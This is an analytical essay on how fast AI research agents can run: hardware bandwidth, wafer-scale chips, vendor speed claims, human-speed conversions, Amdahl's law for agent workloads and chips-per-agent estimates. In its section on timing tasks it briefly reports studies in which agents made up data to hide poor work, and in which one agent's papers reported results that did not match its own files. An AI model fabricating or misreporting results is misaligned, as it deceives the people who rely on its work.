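Diffusion language models start from a block of masked or random tokens and revise many positions in each pass, instead of generating tokens in order, so they can need far fewer passes than tokens. Each pass reads the weights once for the whole block, much as in prefill, but it also does arithmetic for every position, so the method is less attractive in large batches. In May 2025, Google reported 1,479 tokens per second for its experimental Gemini Diffusion. In Google's own tests, the model roughly matched Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small conventional model, at coding, but scored 40%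 against 57% on graduate-level science questions. These old, self-reported figures do not show that a diffusion model can match the large models that research agents use. Speculative decoding does not raise this concern about quality, because the large model still decides every token. Leviathan and colleagues note that a model that writes all its tokens at once could serve as the drafter, so the two methods can also be combined.

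### Keeping the weights on the processor

Guessing spreads each reading of the weights over more tokens. Storing the weights in SRAM also speeds up generation, because the chip can read them faster. Designers can divide SRAM into many blocks that all deliver data at once. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) models a chip with 128 such blocks, each delivering 512 bytes per clock cycle. Together they provide 117 terabytes per second, almost 15 times the bandwidth of a B200.

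Keeping data on the processor also saves energy. Patel and Singh report that fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, hundreds of times as much as reading them from SRAM.

Groq's first chips had about 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes per second, according to Epoch AI. Such a chip can read its whole memory in 3 microseconds, while an H100 needs 24 milliseconds. The 70-billion-weight example model would fill about 300 of these chips at 8 bits. Working one after another, as in a pipeline, they would read all the weights in 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 2.7 milliseconds for eight H100s reading in parallel. This is why Groq could rely on pipelines, which do little for speed on ordinary chips.

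Chips with faster memory gain much less in tokens per second than in bandwidth. Groq's chips had 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, but in 2024 its service was two to three times as fast as the best NVIDIA-based one. This roughly matches the cube-root rule for reading time, since the cube root of 24 is 2.9.

Cerebras makes each chip from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of processors. Parts of an AI model on the same wafer can exchange results without cables or switches. In Davies and colleagues' model of a wafer-sized chip, an exchange across the whole wafer takes as little as 0.8 microseconds.

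### Twelve wafers for one model

The drawback of SRAM is its low capacity. The table below lists the chips in Davies and colleagues' study, some of which are hypothetical. The last two columns are calculated from the other columns and the size of Kimi K2.6's weights, which is 500 gigabytes.

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Time to read all of it | Chips needed for 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
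| HBM3e | 96 GB | 4 | 24 ms | 6 |
| HBM4 | 192 GB | 18 | 11 ms | 3 |
| DRAM stacked on the processor | 36 GB | 30 | 1.2 ms | 14 |
| SRAM, ordinary chip | 0.5 GB | 117 | 0.004 ms | 977 |
| SRAM, whole wafer | 11 GB | 2,250 | 0.005 ms | 46 wafers |

Cerebras' actual WSE-3 wafer holds 44 gigabytes, more than the one in the study. A model with 1 trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it needs 12 wafers for its weights alone, or 23 at 8 bits. Storing fewer bits per weight, or distilling the model into a smaller one, reduces both the bytes to read and the number of wafers.

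Twelve wafers have 528 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 28 for the agents' caches. Kimi K2.6 needs 4 gigabytes of cache per 128,000 tokens, so 28 gigabytes is enough for seven agents with contexts of that length, or 1.7 wafers per agent. If each wafer holds a twelfth of the layers, each token passes through the wafers one at a time, so seven agents cannot keep all twelve busy.

A larger instance uses its hardware far better, because each additional wafer can hold 11 more of these caches. With 24 wafers, an instance has room for 139 agents, or 0.17 wafers each. Doubling the hardware from 12 wafers to 24 therefore allows 20 times as many agents, as far as memory is concerned. But running only a handful of fast agents on a trillion-weight model still takes at least 12 wafers, whereas three B200s can hold the same weights. With Groq's first chips, the minimum would be about 2,200.

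### Speeds that vendors report

OpenAI now sells access to a large model on this kind of hardware. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras machines at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times as fast as its standard service, which would make the standard speed roughly 54 tokens per second if both figures refer to the same conditions. According to Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), the faster version loses no quality, and only selected customers had access at first. OpenAI warns in *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* that capacity is limited.

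Both companies have an interest in these claims, and "up to" describes a maximum rather than the speed an agent gets over a working day. Speed alone is not enough to work out how many wafers each agent occupies, since that depends on the size of the instance and how many agents share it. Cerebras (2026) has introduced a newer machine, the CS-4, so the count of 12 wafers applies only to the WSE-3.

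Smaller models run faster on the same hardware. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that runs on the WSE-3. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports that it generates more than 1,000 tokens per second.

NVIDIA reports that the Groq 3 LPX generates about 3,400 tokens per second on a model with 31 billion weights. If each token uses all the weights and they are stored at 8 bits, running one agent at that speed without guessed tokens would require reading 105 terabytes per second, 13 times what a B200 can deliver. This figure also comes from a vendor, and the model takes up a sixteenth as much memory as Kimi K2.6, so it can't be used to predict how fast the same hardware would run a trillion-weight model.

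### How fast a single agent could get

Davies and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, calculated how fast decoding could be if software added no delays at all. Their step time is the larger of the arithmetic and reading times, plus three exchanges per layer. They assume that an exchange takes 0.2 microseconds among fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds among more. For a lone agent with 128,000 tokens of context on chips with HBM3e, this gives the following speeds in tokens per second:

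| Chips | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 378 | 80 | 52 |
| 32 | 990 | 271 | 195 |
| 128 | 1,900 | 743 | 657 |

With a 4,000-token context, Llama 3 70B reaches 2,100 tokens per second on 128 chips. Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware can reach 2,000 tokens per second per user, and that HBM4, stacked DRAM or SRAM would allow 1,500 to 2,800 even with long contexts.

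These speeds are upper limits, and real systems fall much further short of them than "easily reach" in their summary suggests. For Llama 3 70B on 128 chips, exchanges between chips already take almost three quarters of the step. With the 2.4 microseconds that Shen and colleagues measured for very small messages among 64 chips, the same calculation gives about 1,400 tokens per second instead of 2,100. Kernel launches would lower the speed further.

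By contrast, the limit for DeepSeek-V3 should be higher than the table shows. The table's figures are close to what the chips would achieve if they read the entire model for every token, but serving a lone agent requires reading only a few of the experts per token.

Running a single agent on 128 chips is also unnecessary. In the study, lowering the speed of Llama 3 70B from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second raised output per watt almost 30-fold. The lower speed corresponds to a batch of about 32, or 4 chips per agent instead of 128. The gain was smaller for Llama 3.1 405B. Long contexts also reduce the gain, because every agent adds a cache to read.

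Davies and colleagues find that DRAM designs, including those that use HBM, generally produce more tokens per dollar and per watt than SRAM designs. At low speeds, the SRAM chips and wafers are almost ten times less cost-effective. Each SRAM read takes far less energy, but holding the model requires so many chips that each chip serves few agents. With DRAM, large batches spread the energy of reading the weights over many tokens.

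The order reverses at the highest speeds, at least for a small model with short contexts. For Llama 3 70B at 4,000 tokens, the wafer design is 1.6 times as fast as the HBM3e system, and at that speed it delivers at least ten times as many tokens per watt. The study is less clear about long contexts. It describes SRAM designs as unable to serve this model at 128,000 tokens, but its summary lists them among the designs that exceed 1,500 tokens per second at that length. DRAM is therefore the better choice for running many agents at moderate speed, and SRAM is suitable for running a few very fast agents whose contexts fit in its memory.

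According to Davies and colleagues, better hardware alone will not bring an agent to 10,000 tokens per second. That will take smaller models, shorter contexts or algorithms that produce several tokens at once. Their calculation leaves out speculative decoding, which is one such algorithm. At 3.36 tokens per round, 10,000 tokens per second would require about 3,000 rounds per second. In each round, the small model would have to draft four tokens, one after another, and the large model would have to check them, within a third of a millisecond.

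## Converting tokens per second into speed relative to a human researcher

An agent that generates 200 tokens per second writes about 150 words per second, at three quarters of a word per token. Dividing this by a human rate gives the agent's speed relative to a human, which depends heavily on the rate chosen. People speak at roughly 150 words per minute, or 2.5 per second, so the agent writes 60 times as fast as a person speaks. It writes 20 times as fast as a person reads, using Epoch AI's reading rate of 10 tokens per second.

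AI 2027 instead compares agents with human thought. It equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks 10 words per second. By that standard, the agent is 15 times as fast as a person. The forecast's own numbers do not quite match. It projects 430 tokens per second for late 2027, which is 32 times human speed, while 50 times would require 667 tokens per second.

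The table converts three speeds, including 50 tokens per second, which is close to what standard services deliver, and 750, the maximum OpenAI advertises for its Ultrafast tier.

| What counts as human speed | 50 tokens/s | 200 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s | Tokens/s needed for 10 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, 1 word/s | 38 | 150 | 560 | 13 |
| Speaking, 2.5 words/s | 15 | 60 | 225 | 33 |
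| Reading, 7.5 words/s | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| Thinking, 10 words/s | 3.8 | 15 | 56 | 133 |
| Same task, 60,000 tokens per hour of human work | 3 | 12 | 45 | 167 |
| Same task, 600,000 tokens per hour of human work | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1,667 |

Typing speed, which comes from a comment under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, overstates the model's advantage most, because researchers think far more than they type. Using the speaking rate means treating a model's reasoning as an inner monologue and assuming that people think no faster than they talk. The reading rate measures how fast people take in text rather than how fast they produce it. It is also a high estimate, and at a more typical 240 words per minute, the multiples in that row would nearly double. AI 2027's rate allows for thoughts that never become words, but it is a guess because nobody can count those thoughts.

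The last two rows use invented token counts. They compare how long the agent and a person take to finish the same task:

human-speed multiple = human time × tokens per second / tokens the agent needs

The other conversions also implicitly assume how many tokens a model needs to make as much progress as a person makes in an hour. AI 2027's rate of ten words per second is equivalent to assuming 48,000 tokens, and the speaking rate is equivalent to assuming 12,000.

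### A token is not a fixed amount of thought

A model has to write out many things that a person does without words. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak et al., 2026) traced Claude Code running on two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B. With reasoning switched on, thinking made up 46% to 68% of Gemma's output and 29% to 41% of Qwen's. Much of the rest was tool calls, which include every command and file edit.

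An agent can also waste tokens, which tokens per second doesn't measure. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Gemma averaged 18 rounds of tool use per task with reasoning and 109 without it. In the runs without reasoning, 95% of its 2,757 attempted edits failed.

A researcher may recognise a familiar bug at a glance, while a model might write 2,000 tokens before reaching the same diagnosis. At 200 tokens per second, that takes 10 seconds, so the agent is slower at this step despite its speed multiple of 15 or 60. The conversion from tokens to words is also imprecise. The comment that gives the typing speed equates 50 tokens per second with about 20 words per second, roughly half the 37.5 you would get at three quarters of a word per token.

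Chip clock speed is a much worse basis for comparison, because no useful piece of thinking fits into one clock cycle. Some people conclude that AI thinks millions of times faster than humans because a chip's clock runs at about a billion cycles per second, while a synapse typically fires 1 to 100 times per second. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an A100 needs about 30 cycles just to read from its nearest cache. A matrix multiplication that uses the chip well takes at least 100 microseconds, and a model with 100 layers needs at least 200 of them in a row, so each token takes at least 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million clock cycles.

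The resulting 50 tokens per second was not a lasting limit, since OpenAI now advertises 750. The argument against clock speed still holds, because even at that rate a chip running at a billion cycles per second goes through more than a million cycles per token.

The post then overcorrects, concluding that models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. It bases this on an estimate that a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, enough to run a current model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. This argument confuses computing capacity with serial speed, which the post itself distinguishes for chips. A brain may do a lot of work in parallel and still take an hour over an argument that a model finishes in a minute.

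### Timing the same task

Measuring how long an agent takes to finish a task avoids having to decide how much human work a token equals. *AI 2027* uses this measure to define a "superhuman coder", in a passage quoted in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. A superhuman coder finishes coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer needs, but it does not necessarily write or think 30 times as fast. It could think 20 times as fast as a human and still finish in that time if it took fewer wrong turns.

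Task times therefore mix speed with skill. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed far more thinking time than top players to match them. A better program on the same computer would have counted as faster by this measure.

The comparison also means little unless the agents' work is as good as the humans'. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, writing and design. The agents took 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast, but their work was worse, and they often hid the problems by making up data.

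Research projects are harder to compare because people rarely do the same project twice. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes agents that carried out studies with human participants, from idea to manuscript, in about 17 hours each, excluding data collection. The paper says that human-led work can take weeks to months, but no human team was timed. The agents were about 5 times as fast if human-led work takes two 40-hour weeks, and about 30 times as fast if it takes three months at the same hours.

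Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* that elapsed time can be a very misleading measure of research speed. They had three commercial agents write 117 computer science papers. Kimi Code took 4.1 hours per paper on average, Codex 6.8 and Claude Code 13.0. But in 77% of Kimi Code's papers, the reported results did not match the agent's own files, compared with 5% of Codex's. Zhang and colleagues link Kimi Code's short times to experiments it did not fully carry out. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference, so these times don't show how fast agents are relative to humans at research of that standard.

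Working hours also affect the comparison. An agent can run 168 hours a week while a person works about 40, so an agent working at the same speed as a person would finish in about a quarter of the calendar time. Tokens per second does not include this factor of about 4.2.

### What faster decoding leaves unchanged

An agent's work includes many steps that do not depend on how fast it produces tokens. A compiler takes as long as before, and so do a test suite, a web page, a training run and a colleague who has to approve a command. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the effect on the whole task. If decoding takes up a fraction f of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the overall speedup is:

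S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The first term in the denominator is the time that stays the same, and the second is the decoding time after the speedup. Suppose decoding becomes ten times as fast. If decoding originally took half of the task's time, the task now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, a speedup of 1.8. If decoding took 90%, the task now takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, a speedup of 5.3. Another tenfold increase in decoding speed would raise these speedups to only 2.0 and 9.2, and they cannot exceed 2 and 10 however fast decoding becomes.

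The value of f also depends on the starting speed. An agent that spends 90% of its time decoding when it decodes at 50 tokens per second would spend 47% of its time decoding at 500 tokens per second.

### How agents divide their time between model and tools

Several groups have measured the division, with very different results. Yuan and colleagues ran their models on their own server with two H100s, on five benchmarks that include programming, data analysis and web research. *SPORK* (2026) covers three sets of tasks that rely on databases or web searches. *AgentCgroup* (2026) covers short coding tasks and includes the time needed to start the agent and its isolated environment. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded real work instead of benchmarks, collecting about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex between September 2025 and June 2026.

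The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law on the assumption that all of the model's time is decoding.

| Source | Model's share of elapsed time | Overall speedup if decoding is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 71–98% | 2.8–8.5 |
| *SPORK*, counting all time outside tools as the model's | 63–84% | 2.3–4.1 |
| *AgentCgroup* | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues, from a user's request to the reply | 41% | 1.6 |
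| Zhu and colleagues, whole sessions | 3.3% | 1.03 |

A few slow calls account for most of the tool time. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median tool call takes 0.3 seconds, but the 4% of calls that last longer than a minute take up 85% of the time. Faster decoding therefore speeds up a typical short request a good deal and a long one very little. In *AgentCgroup*, running tests took 73% of the time spent on shell commands with one of the two models and 45% with the other, and installing packages took about 10%. Running tools in parallel saves a limited amount of time because, according to *SPORK*, only 15% to 25% of tool calls in two common benchmarks could run alongside the call before them.

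The low figure for *AgentCgroup* is partly due to its short tasks, which lasted 5 to 11 minutes on average. Start-up took 31% to 48% of the total time. On a task of several hours, the same start-up time would be a small share of the total.

Some of the time in the tool column is model time, because Yuan and colleagues count a subagent's work as a tool call. On web research tasks, these calls took between 5 and 15 minutes on average, depending on the model. Faster decoding would shorten much of that time too, so their range understates the possible gain.

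In commercial services, however, much of the model's time is not spent decoding. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex waits 3.1 seconds for the first token in each step and then decodes at 61 tokens per second. At that speed, the median Codex output of 184 tokens takes 3.0 seconds. Decoding ten times as fast would cut the step from 6.1 seconds to 3.4, making the model's part of the work 1.8 times as fast. If this waiting made up half of all model time in their data, the speedup for a whole request would fall from 1.6 to about 1.2. Yuan and colleagues found that decoding took 91% to 98.6% of model time, but they kept the load low enough for every agent's cache to stay in memory. A project that runs its own chips can keep the load this low more easily than a customer of a busy service.

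Waiting for people took up 92.3% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' sessions. Many developers left sessions open for hours or days. Counting at most one hour for each pause lowers the human share to 64%, while tools account for 21% and the model for 14.5%. An autonomous research agent would avoid most of these pauses, so the figures for single requests are a better guide to its speed.

### The reported gain from Ultrafast

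Cerebras reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable office work, 5.6 times as fast in Ultrafast mode. Cerebras ran the test itself on 31 July 2026, using Codex at medium reasoning effort. OpenAI's announcement of the service does not mention the result.

Cerebras calls the baseline only "GPT 5.6 Sol" and does not name a service tier. It is probably the Standard tier, which OpenAI says is up to 14 times slower than Ultrafast, but the announcement does not confirm this. If it is, and if decoding really was 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law gives the share of time that the slower version spent decoding:

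f = (1 − 1/5.6) / (1 − 1/14) = 0.88

The remaining 12% would limit the speedup to about 8.7 however fast decoding became. Since 14 is a maximum, the average gain in decoding speed was probably smaller, which would make decoding's share larger. With an average gain of 8, that share would be 94%. Both shares fit the more model-heavy workloads in Yuan and colleagues' tests. The calculation also assumes that both versions wrote the same number of tokens and waited equally long for the first one. Cerebras does not report the token counts or the waiting times.

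Another comparison by Cerebras can't be used to calculate f, because the two models compared may have written very different numbers of tokens per question. GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes, 7 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Cerebras puts Sol's output speed at 11 times Fable 5's.

### When experiments take most of the time

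AI research often involves training runs, which take far longer than the tool calls in office work or ordinary programming. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, for 104 hours to improve a small language model. Reasoning took up 15 of about 416 agent-hours, or 3.6%, and the agents spent 87% of the time waiting for jobs. A typical agent turn lasted 4 seconds, a full evaluation 26 minutes, and a reinforcement-learning run 1.6 hours.

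Making the agents reason ten times faster would have shortened this project by at most about 3%. Even that is optimistic, because the agents kept several jobs going at once. Less than 1% of GPU time was spent idle waiting for an agent, so faster agents would have had almost no free GPUs for more experiments.

Other projects show a similar pattern. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), one agent worked for about ten weeks, and roughly 90% of that time went to training or waiting in a queue for chips. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) reports that research agents spent between 35% and 95% of their time waiting for training or for their results to be graded. This range is so wide that no single value of f suits all AI research.

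Some experiments consist mostly of calls to a language model, so faster decoding can shorten them too. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a research agent improved a program that used other language models to write strategies for simulated games. The research agent's work took 41% of the project's 62 hours. Strategy writing by the other models took 86% to 97% of evaluation time. Speeding up only the research agent tenfold would have made the project at most 1.6 times as fast. Speeding up all the models tenfold could have made it about 6 to 9 times as fast, if nearly all the agent's time was decoding.

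This distinction bears on OpenAI's claim that Ultrafast lets its researchers replace overnight batches of experiments with several rounds in a working day. The claim is plausible if the experiments mainly query a model or analyse data, but Ultrafast does not shorten an overnight training run.

The choice of conversion matters less when a project includes long experiments, because agents and human researchers both have to wait for them. For example, a project might require 20 hours of thinking from a person and 20 hours of training runs. At 200 tokens per second, an agent thinks 15 times as fast as a person by AI 2027's rate and 60 times as fast by the speaking rate. It would finish the whole project 1.9 times as fast in the first case and 2.0 times as fast in the second. With only 2 hours of training runs, the multiples would be 6.6 and 9.4. The conversion matters most for work with few experiments,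 such as mathematics.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* uses this kind of bottleneck to question the forecast's much larger speedups, which reach 2,000 times for AI research as a whole. Such a gain requires almost every part of the work to become faster, including data collection and safety testing. AI 2027 argues that better judgement can make up for slow experiments. If experiments take half of researchers' time and get no faster, an AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the pace of progress.

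That reply is valid, because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, and a better researcher needs fewer of them. But the gain in this example comes from skill, and decoding speed contributes only if agents use the extra tokens to make better choices. Zhou and colleagues' agents could have made better choices, because they tried few alternatives to their first approach and rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct. During a 1.6-hour training run, an agent that thinks ten times as fast could do ten times as much checking and planning without delaying anything. How much this would improve the results is unknown, since Zhou and colleagues ran only one campaign and did not vary the agents' speed.

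## Computing chips per agent at different speeds

AI 2027 estimated in April 2025 how many research agents a leading AI company could run in 2027, and how fast. The estimate uses a hypothetical chip and model. The chip is as large as 60 H100s and has 17.8 terabytes of HBM. Its memory bandwidth is 720 terabytes per second, as much as 90 B200s, so it is closer to a GB200 rack than to a single chip. The model has the equivalent of 10 trillion dense weights, so every decoding step reads all of them.

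### Reproducing the AI 2027 estimate

The weights take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. One chip can hold them and have 12.8 terabytes left, of which AI 2027 sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes. The remaining 11 terabytes hold the caches of 440 agents, each using 25 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens of context.

With 440 agents, each step reads 5 terabytes of weights and 11 terabytes of caches. That takes 22 milliseconds at 720 terabytes per second, so each agent gets 45 tokens per second. A thousand chips, each with one copy of the model, can serve 440,000 agents.

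For the fastest agents, AI 2027 spreads each copy of the model over ten chips and serves only ten agents per copy. The caches add 0.25 terabytes to the 5 terabytes of weights, and the ten chips together read 7,200 terabytes per second, so each agent gets about 1,350 tokens per second. However, 1,000 chips serve only 1,000 agents at this speed.

AI 2027's forecast for early 2027 lies between these extremes, with 300,000 agents running at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips, or 75 agents per chip. AI 2027 does not give the set-up behind these figures, but four chips serving a batch of 300 agents reproduce them. Each step reads 5 terabytes of weights and 7.5 terabytes of caches at 2,880 terabytes per second, which gives each agent 230 tokens per second.

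| | One chip, batch of 440 | Four chips, batch of 300 | Ten chips, batch of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens/s per agent | 45 | 230 | 1,350 |
| Chips per agent | 0.0023 | 0.013 | 1 |
| Tokens/s per chip | 19,800 | 17,300 | 1,350 |
| Agents on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 75,000 | 1,000 |
| B200s with the same bandwidth, per agent | 0.2 | 1.2 | 90 |
| Hardware cost per agent, at $600,000 per chip | $1,400 | $8,000 | $600,000 |

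Going from 45 to 230 tokens per second makes agents five times as fast and lowers throughput per chip by only 13%. Going from 230 to 1,350 tokens per second makes them almost six times as fast but takes 75 times as many chips per agent.

The difference comes from how many agents share each reading of the weights. Every token requires reading one 25-gigabyte cache, plus a share of the 5 terabytes of weights. That share is 11 gigabytes with 440 agents and 17 with 300, so the smaller batch adds little to the total, but the share rises to 500 gigabytes with ten agents.

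Agents can run at high speed without the full 75-fold increase in chips per agent, even on AI 2027's own assumptions. With 100 agents on the ten chips instead of 10, each step would read 7.5 terabytes. Each agent would still get 960 tokens per second, which is 30% slower than with 10 agents, and would need a tenth of a chip, which is 90% less.

AI 2027 forecasts that the model will shrink to 2 trillion weights by late 2027, when 10,000 chips would run 600,000 agents at 430 tokens per second each. That is 25,800 tokens per second per chip, only 1.5 times the early 2027 figure, even though the model is a fifth of the size. If the caches stay at 25 gigabytes, reading them limits a chip to 28,800 tokens per second, however small the model gets. The forecast's summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which would require 2.6 times the output in the forecast's table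 and more than twice the cache-reading limit.

### Testing the estimate

AI 2027 counts only the time to read memory. It acknowledges that its curves do not fully account for delays between chips but expects the effect to be small, which is doubtful for the fastest agents. With 250 layers and four reductions per layer, each token requires 1,000 exchanges between chips. If each exchange takes 1 microsecond, together they add 1 millisecond to a step that otherwise takes 0.74 milliseconds, and the speed falls from 1,350 to about 575 tokens per second. If each takes 6.8 microseconds, the start-up delay Epoch AI uses for H100s, the speed falls to 133 tokens per second.

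The next table shows all three set-ups, including the one based on the 2.4 microseconds that Shen and colleagues measured for very small messages on a GB200 rack. The last row instead uses Epoch AI's calibration to real tests, which assumes 30% of the rated bandwidth and adds 5 milliseconds per step.

| Tokens/s per agent | One chip, batch of 440 | Four chips, batch of 300 | Ten chips, batch of 10 |
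|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 45 | 230 | 1,350 |
| 1 microsecond per exchange | 45 | 187 | 575 |
| 2.4 microseconds | 45 | 148 | 320 |
| 6.8 microseconds | 45 | 90 | 133 |
| Epoch AI's calibration | 13 | 51 | 135 |

At 6.8 microseconds per exchange, the ten-chip agents are only 1.5 times as fast as the four-chip agents but still need 75 times as many chips. This resembles the ceiling that Epoch AI predicted for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, where running agents 1.85 times as fast took 64 times as many chips per agent. Delays also make very small batches less worthwhile. At 1 microsecond per exchange, raising the ten-chip batch from 10 to 100 lowers each agent's speed from 575 to 490 tokens per second but cuts the chips per agent to a tenth.

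Speculative decoding, which AI 2027 leaves out, would recover some of the lost speed. With four guessed tokens per pass and an 80% acceptance rate, 133 passes per second would yield about 450 tokens per second, ignoring the time spent drafting.

The four-chip case could be slower than the table shows, because the chips have to exchange more data for its larger batch. AI 2027 assumes that the model represents each token by 50,000 numbers, so at 16 bits per number, an exchange for 300 agents involves up to 30 megabytes. Sending that much takes about 17 microseconds at 1.8 terabytes per second, the speed of a GB200 chip's links. A chip as large as 60 H100s would probably have far more links, but the forecast gives no link speed for it.

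Arithmetic is a more serious problem for the large batches. Each token takes 20 trillion operations, so a step for 440 agents takes 8,800 trillion. AI 2027 puts the chip's computing power at that of 100 H100s, or 200,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At that rate, the arithmetic takes 44 milliseconds, twice as long as reading the memory, and agents get 23 tokens per second instead of 45. The four-chip agents would get 133 instead of 230. The original speeds are possible only if the chip calculates twice as fast with 4-bit numbers and runs close to its rated speed.

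If arithmetic sets the limit, both set-ups produce 10,000 tokens per second per chip, so the first large gain in speed does not reduce throughput. AI 2027's conclusion that moderate speed takes little extra compute is therefore better supported than its absolute numbers.

AI 2027's estimate of a 25-gigabyte cache also depends on an unstated assumption of tenfold compression. A model that stores a full key and value of 50,000 numbers each, in 250 layers, for 20,000 tokens, has to store 500 billion numbers, which take up 250 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. At that size, one chip could hold only 44 agents.

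Such compression is realistic. Llama 3 70B already stores about an eighth of what a full key and value for every layer would take, and Kimi K2.6 needs only 31 kilobytes per token, compared with 1,250 in AI 2027's estimate. However, the assumed context of 20,000 tokens is short for an agent. With 100,000 tokens, each cache would grow to 125 gigabytes, and the four chips could serve only 60 agents instead of 300 at 230 tokens per second. The fastest agents would lose only about 15% of their speed, because the weights would still make up most of what their chips read.

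### What DeepSeek's service achieved

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the V3 and R1 models, published figures for its service over 24 hours in February 2025. The figures are enough to calculate chips per agent for a system serving real users, counting each stream of output as one agent.

DeepSeek's service produced 168 billion output tokens in one day, and users received 20 to 22 tokens per second on average, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that the service ran on an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that each decoding server produced 14,800 tokens per second and each server processing prompts took in 73,700.

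A decoding server therefore produced 1,850 tokens per second per chip. Dividing each stream's 21 tokens per second by this rate gives 0.011 chips per stream, or about 88 streams per chip.

Those figures leave out the chips used for prefill. The service took in 608 billion input tokens, which would occupy 95 servers all day at 73,700 tokens per second each. The output would occupy another 131. The total is 227 servers, almost exactly the reported average, so about 42% of the chips were processing input. Counting all the chips, each stream needed 0.02 chips, almost twice the figure for decoding alone.

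DeepSeek's speed is now well below the roughly 50 tokens per second of standard services, and the software has improved. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (May 2025) reported 22,300 output tokens per second per server of eight H100s, about 50% more than DeepSeek's own service. But this was a test with inputs of about 2,000 tokens, without the changing demand of a public service.

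Estimates based on the first weeks after a model's release can be far too pessimistic, because software can improve quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked the performance of DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro from its release in April 2026. At 50 tokens per second per user, B200 throughput rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt of power by early June. At 2.17 kilowatts per chip, that is a rise from about 650 to 1,085 tokens per second per chip on unchanged hardware. On AMD's MI355X, throughput rose more than 100-fold in the first month, because the initial software barely worked.

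The B200 result corresponds to 0.046 chips per agent if it includes only output tokens. But SemiAnalysis often counts input and output tokens together. If it did so here, with 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, the figure would be about 0.4.

The same uncertainty affects the absolute numbers in SemiAnalysis' tests of R1, but not comparisons between chips. At 50 tokens per second per user, an H100 handles 74 tokens per second (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*), an H200 handles 982 (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*) and a B300 handles 1,779 (*Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*). An agent needs 13 times as many H100s as H200s, although the H200 has only about 1.4 times the memory bandwidth. Memory capacity probably explains much of this difference. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and the H100 has 80, so eight H200s can hold the model with plenty of room for caches. The tests also differ in software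 and date.

Using fewer chips per agent does not always lower the cost. The B300 serves almost twice as many R1 users as the H200, but SemiAnalysis puts the cost per million tokens at $0.35 on the B300 and $0.34 on the H200.

### What fast and slow service costs

Developers of the largest closed models do not publish their batch sizes or chip counts, but they publish prices. If the price of a token were proportional to the chip time needed to generate it, the ratio of the fast tier's price to the standard tier's would equal the factor by which throughput per chip falls. Multiplying this ratio by the speedup would give the factor by which chips per agent increase.

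Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 on 7 February 2026. It cost $150 per million output tokens instead of the standard $25 (Willison, 2026), and Anthropic said it was 2.5 times as fast. Six times the price per token for 2.5 times the speed would imply 15 times as many chips per agent. A half-price offer ran until 16 February, so some accounts give the price as three times the standard rate.

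The sixfold price no longer applies. Anthropic cut it to double the standard rate with Opus 4.8, while still advertising 2.5 times the speed, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. Anthropic's *Pricing* now lists these rates for output:

| Price per million output tokens | Batch | Standard | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $20 | $40 | $80 |

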